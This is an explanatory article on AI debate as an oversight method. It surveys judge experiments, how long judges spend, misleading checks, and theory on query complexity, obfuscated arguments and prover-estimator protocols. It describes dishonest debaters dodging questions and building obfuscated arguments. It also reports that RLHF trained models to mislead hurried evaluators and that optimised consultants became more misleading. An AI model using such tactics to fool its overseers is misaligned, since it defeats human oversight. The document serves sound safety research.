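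Human judges chose the right answer in about 88% of debates, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate. Letting them ask questions made little difference. The debaters were models from early 2024, much weaker than current ones, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. Judges also had less need to ask questions than in the COVID-19 debate. The stories contained few technical terms, the software had already dealt with requests for sources, and each debater had a reason to ask the other whatever the judge might have asked. Later work doesn't settle how much questions help. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, for example, human judges read finished debates, so the experiments didn't test the effect of questions.

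### How OpenAI's debaters avoided answering

Barnes and colleagues found in 2019 that a question achieves little if a debater can avoid answering it. At first, their debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts but tended to rush. The researchers then brought in more capable judges who could talk to the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

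One of their physics questions is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and still weighs the same after it melts. In a debate on a similar problem, the honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. A bubble is an extreme case of varying density, so a plain yes would have come close to conceding. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked the honest debater a new question. A judge who didn't know the physics could easily have thought it reasonable to ask for a definition, and forgotten that the first question was never answered.

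Barnes and colleagues responded by tightening the rules, which made it much harder to change the subject. Both debaters now had to present at the same time an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. Each debater had to accept or challenge each objection. If they challenged one, the next round was about that objection alone, and the winner of the final round won the whole debate.

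Dishonest debaters then took advantage of vague wording. It's hard to describe an unfamiliar physical idea precisely in 250 characters, so a debater whose claim was attacked could say that the claim had meant something else. To prevent this, the researchers let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about the coming objection, so it can't tailor its answer to it. If its answer contradicts what the opponent says later, the questioner can show both to the judge. Barnes told Filan that this was one of the changes that made debate seem much more promising to her.

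Because a person can't be copied the way an AI model can, the 2019 experiments used substitutes, such as teams of two in place of a debater and a copy. The questioner could ask the same thing about ten times and choose which answer to show. This happened outside the main debate, so the judge only had to read a question and an answer of up to 200 characters each. The opponent, who knows the subject, is also more likely than the judge to know what to ask.

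This method would catch a debater who changes their story, but not one whose argument is consistent and misleading from the start. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were all true. A judge who asks about those claims will get true answers and may trust the argument more as a result.

### When a few checks do harm

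A judge who doesn't trust the debaters can check their claims with someone else. One researcher tested this with AI models, using page-long descriptions of three invented continents. In each debate, two copies of a language model had access to one description and argued for opposite answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge, another model, saw only the debate. Before deciding, it could ask a separate model with access to the description whether the text supported a claim. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

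There were 106 questions and three debates on each, which made 318 debates. The researcher used two judges, a larger model with the same abilities as the debaters and a much smaller one. This is how often they sided with the dishonest debater:

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

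The larger judge made six mistakes in 318 debates without any checks and 28 with one check per debate. More true information shouldn't make a judge who weighs evidence correctly do worse on average, since it can ignore whatever doesn't matter. The debates in which the judges went from right to wrong show that they received some false answers and also drew wrong conclusions from true ones.

About 60% of those cases for the larger judge began with a misleading reply. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The correct reply was "not addressed", but the model checking the text replied "no", which made the honest debater seem to be lying.

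The smaller judge had a different problem. In about 80% of its cases, it checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and took this as a reason to believe the rest. This is a mistake because a good liar mostly relies on real facts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of an honest debater's factual claims are true and 70% of a dishonest debater's are. An honest debater's claim is then only about 1.3 times as likely to be confirmed as a dishonest debater's. If the arguments had already persuaded the judge at 20 to 1 that a debater was dishonest, a "yes" should lower those odds only to about 16 to 1, so a judge who treats it as proof of honesty ignores nearly everything they learned from the debate.

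A judge's questions are more useful when they check claims the debaters dispute. One of the debates was about whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. Both sides accepted that the country's iron production had overtaken its earlier bronze production and that its rival had lost toll revenue, so checking either fact would not have helped settle the debate. They disagreed about whether the loss of revenue was temporary and whether iron was an inferior substitute, so those were the points worth checking.

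The perfect score with 20 checks is weak evidence because it comes from only 39 debates. A judge that was wrong 5.3% of the time would have about a 12% chance of judging all 39 correctly. A judge with the error rate the larger model had without checks would do so nearly half the time. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether many checks are better than none.

People may handle a check better than these models did, but they can make the same mistakes. Miller's one known error in the COVID-19 debate concerned laboratory mice and had no effect on either judge's odds. A judge who had time to check only one claim, and happened to choose that one, would have found the better-informed debater wrong and might have trusted him less about everything else.

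Judges can reduce this risk by showing the result of a check to both debaters before relying on it. In the experiment, the judge asked its questions after the debate had ended, so neither debater could comment on the replies. Given the chance, the honest debater could have explained in one sentence that the text didn't mention any dispute over the penalty.

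## How long do judges spend in AI debate experiments, and what does the time buy?

People who rate AI output for training usually decide quickly. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 4,200 ratings of AI responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, which took a little under a minute on average. Explaining the choice aloud afterwards took about five minutes more. In two of the experiments described below, judges of AI debates took roughly ten minutes per verdict. People who read a debate in one of these experiments did 28 percentage points better than people who had not, while judges in the other improved by seven points.

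### Debates about short stories

The first experiments used difficult comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, but the judge could see little or none of it. In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the text and a debate of one or two turns. The debates did not significantly change the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues later suggested that the judges may have learned more from skimming the text than from the arguments, and that debaters had less reason to make true claims because they never had to defend them for long.

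Their own experiment the next year let judges see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. A session was about 1,000 words long, which takes four or five minutes to read, and judges also spent time writing their questions.

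Michael and colleagues measured how much judges learned from each round in bits. One bit takes a judge from 50% confidence in the right answer to certainty. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round of debate and lost 0.05 points for each extra round, so continuing raised their scores slightly. They gained only 0.01 bits per round of consultancy, yet they continued consultancies for four rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates. The average consultancy judge finished with a lower score than a judge would get by answering 50% at the start and stopping there.

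The scoring rule partly explains this result because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who moves from 50% to 95% confidence gains 0.9 bits if right and loses 3.3 if wrong. But the penalty is reasonable in oversight, where a supervisor who is confidently wrong can do more harm than one who admits not knowing.

Some debate judges stopped too soon. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's latest reasoning. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. This suggests that more time would help, but the percentages come from only about two dozen wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues did not review the correct verdicts in the same way, and many of those judges may have stopped early too.

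Accuracy also varied widely between judges. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they heard, while the average judge was wrong about one time in six.

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and limited each transcript to 900 words. Their judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The judges spent over a thousand hours judging and made 6,476 judgments. If those hours cover all the judgments, each took at least nine minutes on average.

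These judges had a lot of practice. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, choosing those who tended to agree with the others and explained their verdicts well. Only 953 of the judgments were from the final test. If the 30 recruits shared the other 5,523 equally, each made about 184, which would take about 28 hours at nine minutes each. The practice taught them how to judge debates, but it didn't help them with the specific questions because every story in the test was new to them.

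Judges were right more often when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of the answers were right. About 77% of the less confident verdicts must then have been right. An organizer with a few spare hours should therefore spend them on the verdicts judges were unsure about.

### Eleven minutes on a claim about COVID-19

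People often already have an opinion about a scientific question, but not about the plot of a story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Another was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

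Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then argued for three rounds. After each round the judge wrote a reply, which could include a question for either side. At the end the judge gave a new verdict and confidence rating, with written reasons. The whole task took about 11 minutes.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

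Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. The debates took about 82 hours altogether, less than one judge spent on the COVID-19 origins debate. They produced about 31 additional correct answers, or one for every 2.7 hours of judging. The 448 consultancies took the same time per task, but accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. With consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63% to 56%, while skeptics' accuracy rose from 59% to 64%. The difference between the skeptics' results under debate and consultancy could be due to chance. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of them kept the right answer.

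The comparison with consultancy probably overstates debate's advantage. All 51 debate judges had already taken part in the consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues picked them for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. So they had practice and were more careful than the consultancy judges as a group. Their accuracy before the debates was only two points higher, so they didn't start with much more knowledge. The seven-point gain doesn't depend on this comparison, but people who weren't selected this way might gain less.

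Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings. Rahman and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After 11 minutes with a single adviser, they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

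### Six hundred words on an unfamiliar subject

Carro and colleagues chose little-known subjects, including mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. One debate was about how the United States responded to supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One side argued that the country banned them and so held back an existing market. The other argued that it paid for research and lost interest when the flights proved unworkable. The first answer is correct, but a person who has never heard of Concorde could easily believe the second.

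The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Judges needed two to three minutes to read a debate and were not allowed to look anything up. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody improved through practice.

Of the 92 people who answered the question they had seen debated, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Most of the gain came from judges who began with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate. Among judges with a correct general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Neither group's change is statistically significant on its own, because each group had fewer than 50 people.

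Another 80 people, the consultancy judges, exchanged messages with a single adviser over three rounds. Writing to an adviser is more work than reading a finished debate, but their accuracy did not improve, going from 51% to 49%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than the rise from 58 to 68 among the debate judges, whose accuracy did improve. Pay may have influenced these results, because Carro and colleagues adjusted it during the study. Debate judges earned an average of £16.93 an hour and consultancy judges £11.48.

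Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s flight ban might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question under debate. The plausible range runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing. If the result is real, judges can reuse some of what they learn from a short debate, and part of the time they spend counts as learning about the subject.

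Confidence predicted accuracy less well than in the story experiment. Carro and colleagues pooled two groups of untrained judges, those who had read debates on their own and those who would later discuss them, and found that 61% were right. Accuracy was 74% among judges with confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 28% of the judges and barely improved their accuracy, to 75%.

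The table compares the four experiments. The times for the Michael and Carro experiments are estimates that cover only reading, at 200 to 250 words a minute.

| Experiment | Length | Minutes per verdict | Accuracy without or before debate | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | about 1,000 words | 4–5 (reading) | 50% (guessing) | 84% | 74% |
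| Khan and colleagues | up to 900 words | at least 9 | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | three rounds, with written replies | 11 | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | up to 600 words | 2–3 (reading) | 41% | 58% | 49% |

Judges who spent more time were not more accurate. Khan's judges and Rahman's spent similar amounts of time, but the final accuracy of Khan's judges was 18 points higher. The difference is more likely due to the kind of evidence. In the story experiments, a verified quotation was a fact about the story. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters both reliable sources and misinformation from the web, and judges could not read the sources. An accurate quotation from an unreliable website looks much like one from a medical journal. A judge needs some knowledge of the field to tell them apart, and 11 minutes is too short to acquire it.

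Judges' existing beliefs matter too. Carro and colleagues, writing about AI judges, suggest that debate may help most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to overturn a belief. The human results fit this idea, since judges in debates about stories had no existing beliefs to overturn.

### Three judges instead of one

An organizer with more hours available can give them to one judge or divide them among several. Carro and colleagues tested both voting and discussion in panels of judges.

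The votes combined the answers of judges who had read the same debate separately and were sorted into 72 groups of three afterwards. The majority answer was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the best result in any of the study's human experiments.

These numbers make panels seem more worth the effort than they are. A single judge was right 57.6% of the time. If three such judges made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 61% of the time. The observed 62.5% is close to that, and a panel takes three times as much effort. The improvement from before the debate to after it is statistically significant, but with only 72 groups, the five-point advantage over a single judge could be due to chance.

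Larger panels would improve accuracy slowly. If 25 judges were each right 58% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority would be right about 78% of the time. But judges of the same debate share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Finding or training one judge who is right 80% of the time would be cheaper than paying all 25.

Two to four people who had read a debate discussed it in an online chat for three to ten minutes, which probably took them longer than reading it. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the question with two AI models, each assigned to defend one answer, accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance. On this evidence, a panel should vote without discussing the debate first, at least when its members have no new facts to share. Members who had each checked a different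 source would have more to gain from discussion.

### People compared with AI judges

An AI judge takes seconds, so if it judged as well as a person, there would be little reason to spend 11 minutes of anyone's time. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same kind of debates, and it was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. They then told it to answer as one of the human participants, given that person's age, politics and pandemic beliefs. Its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew whom it was imitating. This is puzzling because half of the people it imitated held mistaken beliefs about the pandemic.

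The model imitating the human judge reached the same verdict as that judge in 66% of debates, but two judges with their levels of accuracy would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The model is therefore of little use for predicting what a particular person would decide.

An AI judge may also do well because it already knows the answer. Carro and colleagues checked this by asking models the questions before the debate. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right 85% of the time, while the human judges were right less than half the time. After the debate, GPT-5.2 improved to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, though the fall was just short of statistically significant. A model's score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of how it would judge a debate on something it doesn't know, the situation oversight is meant for.

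Carro and colleagues created that situation artificially by instructing models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with such a belief was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while the accuracy of people who really held a false belief rose from 20% to 44%. The people seem much more open to correction, but the model had been told both to stay in character and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, and it may have given the first instruction more weight.

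Increasing panels of AI judges from three members to seven did not reliably improve their results. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-member panels that combined different models and identities, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven copies of one model. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of copies, a member in the minority was likely to give in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right.

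In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher on the 2023 story experiment said that models were not yet very good at judging or debating, so the method would probably need a lot of human feedback. Models have improved greatly since then, but the results from Carro and colleagues still give a reason to keep people involved, because the human judges knew the least about the subject and so were most like a future supervisor.

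### What happens when judges are in a hurry

Limited time becomes more dangerous when an AI system has learned from the verdicts of hurried judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training models on human approval made their wrong answers more convincing to evaluators with limited time. Evaluators who can check an answer only superficially reward answers that look right, and the next version of the model learns to produce answers that look better.

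The accuracy figures from Rahman and Carro do not include this effect, because both teams instructed general-purpose models to argue for a side and did not train them on the judges' verdicts. The same judges might do worse against debaters trained on thousands of 11-minute verdicts.

A second debater may prevent some of this, since Wen's evaluators had no opponent to point out the errors. Khan and colleagues made both debaters and consultants, who advise the judge without an opponent, more persuasive by having a model write 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, this made verdicts more accurate in debates but less accurate with consultants. The consultants became more misleading even though picking the best of 16 drafts is much weaker pressure to persuade than long training.

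None of the four experiments in the table randomly varied how much time judges had or whether they did background study, so the main question about effort remains open. Khan and colleagues tested one use of time, judges' questions, but not the amount of time.

Data on how long judges chose to spend can't show how much extra time helps. Suppose judges settle easy questions in one round and struggle with hard ones for five. They will then make more mistakes in the long debates, and more time will seem to make them worse, even if every extra round helped.

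A randomized test of whether more judging time improves accuracy would be practical for short debates. If judges are right 70% of the time after 11 minutes and 80% after 44 minutes, an experimenter needs about 290 judgments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 270 hours of judging, roughly a quarter of what Khan and colleagues used. If each judgment in the long group took 100 hours instead, that group alone would need 29,000 hours.

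### Eleven minutes and a hundred hours

Each judge of the COVID-19 origins debate spent about 545 times as long as a judge in Rahman's experiment. Both groups decided disputed questions about the same virus, but the origins question was much larger. Whether cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones is a single claim that a few studies can settle. The origins dispute contained many such claims, and the judges also had to decide how much each one mattered.

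Miller's slide of about twenty factors gives a rough idea of how much of the ratio is due to size. A judge who divided 100 hours equally among twenty factors would spend five hours on each, which is still 27 times as long as 11 minutes. The judges also checked sources and wrote long verdicts, while Rahman's judges couldn't see any sources and wrote only a few lines.

The origins debate also justified more work because a wrong verdict would have cost Miller or Wilf $100,000, while a wrong verdict in an experiment is one data point among hundreds. An experimenter with a fixed budget usually learns more from 500 hasty verdicts than from one careful one, so the short times partly reflect researchers' convenience. They don't show that 11 minutes is enough for a decision that matters, and a 30% error rate suggests that it isn't.

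Rahman and colleagues could calculate that error rate because they knew which claims were true. Nobody can calculate one for the hundred-hour verdicts, so we can't say how much accuracy the other 99 hours and 49 minutes added. To find out, an organizer would need a question as large as the origins dispute, with an answer they knew but a determined judge could not find in weeks of research. A large scientific study that had finished but not yet published its results might provide one.

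## Can a debate be arranged so that the judge checks only a small part?

The experiments don't show what judges gain from the extra hours of a long debate. Some theorists have instead worked out the least a judge could look at and still always be right. For an argument with a million steps, *Debate is efficient with your time* gives a minimum of about 23 bits, where a bit is a single yes or no. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the judge already knows the subject and that an honest debater can find any mistake.

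The paper calls its measure debate query complexity. Two debaters write statements in turn, one arguing for yes and the other for no. The judge can look at single bits of what they wrote or of the evidence itself, and each look is a query. A question's debate query complexity is the smallest number of queries that, under the best possible rules, always lets the judge reach the right verdict if the honest debater plays well, no matter what the dishonest debater does. The measure counts only the judge's queries, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

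### A lamp and a million log entries

Suppose a lamp is off at first, and a log records whether somebody pressed its switch in each of the next 1,048,576 (2²⁰) minutes. Each press turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. To find out whether the lamp is on at the end, a judge working alone would have to read the whole log, since missing one press would reverse the answer.

In a debate, Alice says the lamp ends up off and Bob says it ends up on. They follow these rules:

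1. Alice writes down the state of the lamp after every entry in the log.
2. Bob gives the number of one entry where he says Alice went wrong.
3. The judge reads that number, which takes 20 queries because 20 binary digits are enough to number all the entries.
4. The judge reads three more bits: the state Alice gave after that entry, the state she gave before it, and the entry itself.

If the lamp was off and somebody pressed the switch, it must now be on. Bob wins if Alice's three bits break this rule, and Alice wins if they follow it. Bob can also win by showing that Alice's last line contradicts her answer.

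If Alice is honest, every line fits and Bob has no error to point to. If she is lying, she starts from a correct state and ends with a wrong one, so one line must be the first wrong one. The line before it is correct, so the three bits don't fit. Bob has to pick that line carefully, because the later lines may agree with each other.

Theorists call this method cross-examination. It works for any argument that Alice can write as a circuit, meaning a series of simple steps that each combine two earlier results by a fixed rule. If the circuit has *s* steps, the judge needs log₂ *s* queries to read which step Bob chose and three more to read that step's result and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ *s* + 3, or 23 for the lamp. Doubling the length of the argument adds one query, so a trillion steps would take about 43.

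Debaters can also narrow a dispute one level at a time, as Alice and Bob did when they counted primes, while the judge reads the whole path. This takes few queries when the argument is shallow. But if a million steps form 1,024 levels, the judge needs 1,025 queries to read the path. Cross-examination still takes 23, though it requires Alice to write out every step.

### Could the judge read even less?

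A debate about the lamp can hardly be arranged so that the judge checks only a small part of it. The judge picks each query based on the earlier answers, so a judge with 20 queries could look at no more than 2²⁰ − 1 different places across all possible debates, one fewer than the number of entries in the log. At least one entry would never affect the verdict, although changing it would reverse the correct answer. The judge therefore needs at least 21 queries. Choosing queries at random doesn't help much, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least 17.

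The paper's main theorem extends this to a very large class of questions, those that an efficient debate can settle. A debate is efficient if its length and the work of its judge, who follows a fixed procedure, grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the size of the question in bits. A judge can settle any such question with a number of queries proportional to log *n*. The debaters hold the original debate, but the judge doesn't read it. Instead, Alice writes out, step by step, how the judge would have worked through it, and Bob points to one faulty step. Conversely, an efficient debate can settle any question that needs only about log *n* queries.

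According to the paper, a million bits of input need only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is a little too generous, because it holds only when the judge's working is about as long as the input. If the working takes *n*³ steps for an input of *n* bits, the same formula gives 63 queries, which is still a tiny number of bits to read.

### One step from a Dublin laboratory

A person can read 23 bits in under a minute. But the judge in the theory knows the rule for every step before the debate starts, and so doesn't have to learn the domain. That assumption is more realistic for a debate about a light switch than for one about a laboratory's records, which fewer people know how to read.

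One step of the measles test in the Cedillo case fits the theory surprisingly well. Twice, the Dublin laboratory reported the virus after skipping the RNA-to-DNA conversion that PCR needs to detect it. A judge needs to read only two entries, "converted: no" and "detected: yes", to see that the result must be wrong.

Finding and reading those entries might take half an hour with an expert pointing to them. Learning enough about PCR to see why they conflict might take a layperson four hours. This one step would then take four and a half hours, but only a few seconds of that count in the theory. If the same judge later hears another dispute about PCR, a similar step might take only half an hour.

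Bustin had already spent more than 1,500 hours searching, so the judge only had to check what Bustin found. Cross-examination is supposed to divide the work this way. But without access to the laboratory's records, Bustin might have been sure that the laboratory's result was wrong and had no entry to point to.

Other steps have no rule to check them against. The judge of the lamp debate can in effect look up the right answer in a table, but no table shows how much weight to give the early cases at the Wuhan market.

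In theory, the debaters can break a hard step into easier ones. Splitting each of a million steps into a thousand smaller ones adds only ten queries, but Alice then has to write out a billion steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the difficulty that the version of an argument a human can judge may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the version the AI can follow is short. To avoid this, the debaters would have to write out only the part in dispute. That saves Alice most of the writing, but Bob has to know which part to dispute before seeing the details.

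### When the honest debater can't find the mistake

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test shows that it does, but doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater says that it doesn't, and splits the argument into the claims that there are no such factors below some number X and that there are none above it.

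The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, which is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on its difficulty. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because a debater who guesses will almost always end up disputing a range that really contains no factor, and will lose. An argument that both debaters know contains a mistake, but in which neither can find it, is called an obfuscated argument.

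Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the argument looks so odd. They were more worried about the physics questions from OpenAI's human debates because, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every one. To build one, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that their answer follows from it, then defends the claim with another of the same kind. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that they can support almost anything.

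An honest argument can be long, and a dishonest opponent can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere, so the judge can't reject every long argument that an opponent calls flawed. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano began to write out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

A judge who checks steps at random is much less likely to find an error than one who knows where to look. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, 23 random checks have a 2.3% chance of finding it.

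### Asking for probabilities instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the second debater an easier task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one of these claims, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. Alice scores only if she gets the direction of Bob's error right, and her score is proportional to the size of the error. The scoring also penalizes Bob if his estimates in one round are inconsistent with those in the round before.

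Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Bob gives each range a 90% chance of being empty. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She is probably right, but Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she splits that range into ten, his error can fall to a hundredth, and another split can reduce it to a thousandth. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't find a large error in Bob's estimates, and her false argument gains her almost nothing.

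Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth on average. Bob's work is comparable to Alice's if she makes only a few claims at a time, but it grows steeply with the number of claims. Going from five claims per round to ten multiplies the upper limit they prove on Bob's work by about 65,000.

Some honest arguments lose under these rules. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps that must all hold, and Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being true, yet Alice can show only that Bob is off by 0.1 percentage points on any one step. The protocol has to reject her argument because an obfuscated one would look the same.

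Alice can therefore count on winning with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect much scientific and legal evidence to be stable, but not mathematical proofs, which they suggest leaving to proof-checking software. An early version of their main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which they have since corrected. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't protect the judge in every debate.

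### How many papers would the judge have to check?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes that last limitation with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks down her claim and says which parts are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the parts at random, with more important parts more likely to be picked, so he doesn't need to know where the mistake is. The debate continues on that part until a person judges the last claim.

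One of their examples is a claim that depends on what published papers support. For 99 papers, the table shows how many a judge would have to check, chosen at random from those Alice relies on, to have a 95% chance of catching her if her conclusion is false.

| What the conclusion requires | Papers Alice relies on | Fewest that must be wrong if she is lying | Papers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from all 99 papers | 99 | 1 | 95 |
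| Support from a majority | 50 | 1 | 48 |
| Support from a majority | 66 | 17 | 10 |
| Support from one named paper | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A judge needs a lot of effort to check an argument when a single decisive mistake could be in many places, but little when the argument depends on one known point. The calculations of the two COVID-19 judges were somewhat like the latter, since both depended on the market cases.

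In the theory, checking whether a paper is correct and supports the claim is a single query. If a judge can do this in an eight-hour day, ten papers take 80 hours. If each paper needs an investigation like Bustin's, ten take 15,000 hours. Someone who read only the published articles could easily have missed what he found.

The judge's work multiplies when each paper rests on further claims. With a two-thirds majority at each of three levels, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion. It takes 191 runs to have a 95% chance of catching Alice. Each run ends in one human judgment, so the judge makes 191 judgments, far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the argument. At half an hour each, these judgments take about 95 hours, close to what each COVID-19 judge spent.

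The 191 judgments far exceed a few dozen bits because Bob no longer knows where the mistake is. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people's answers but nothing about how they reach them.

If an argument is stable enough for random checks, the judge may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that one of two AI models will reliably be truthful, and design protocols in which the judge questions a single model. They suggest making fragile arguments more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add the option of returning the model to a saved state before each question, so that it can't adapt its answer to earlier questions. In tests on computations that would take up to 67 million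 judgments to carry out directly, the checker needed about 76. An image classifier made these judgments, so the tests didn't measure how long a person would take or how often they would err.

### Judges who make mistakes

A judge who misreads each bit 2% of the time, independently, has a 37% chance of making at least one error in 23 readings. This judge would accept about 37% of Alice's lies but reject only 6% of her honest answers. If Alice has broken the rule at one entry in the lamp log and the judge misreads a digit of the number Bob gave, the judge checks the wrong entry, finds nothing wrong and sides with Alice. If she is honest, the same misreading does no harm because every entry is correct.

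A link from Bob's number to the entry would remove 20 of the 23 readings and also reduce the first figure to 6%. Software can't do the same for a step that takes judgment.

Ought (2020), a research organization, tested how well people judge such steps. Experts wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, which took no specialist knowledge to follow, and each judge saw only one step. At least four people judged each of the 207 steps in the longest versions of 49 arguments. Judges of the same step disagreed widely, and the combined verdicts depended heavily on the rule for combining them. The best rule, which Ought chose after seeing the results, classified 69% of the arguments correctly, while another reasonable rule classified 55% correctly. Under one of the rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight of these the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence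 was missing.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for human error in its guarantees. It concerns one AI answering a person's questions, with no opposing debater, but the arithmetic applies to any series of checks. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does properly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does a check properly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person does improperly, so it passes each check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). Multiplying this limit across all the checks gives the highest chance that the claim passes them all. A true claim passes *n* checks with probability at least *cⁿ*, if the AI always answers adequately.

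Suppose each check exposes half of all false claims when done properly, and the person does 99% of checks properly. After five checks, at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 95% of true ones survive. Four checks would let through up to 6.5% of false claims, and 11 could reject more than a tenth of true ones. An organizer who wants to accept no more than 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones should therefore use between five and ten checks. A longer review may also tire the person or leave less time for each check, which would lower *c*.

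Several easy checks can therefore be better than a single thorough one. If a person checks an entire claim at once with a method that would expose any error, but carries it out properly only 94% of the time, they could still accept 6% of false claims. This misses the 5% target, which the five easier checks meet.

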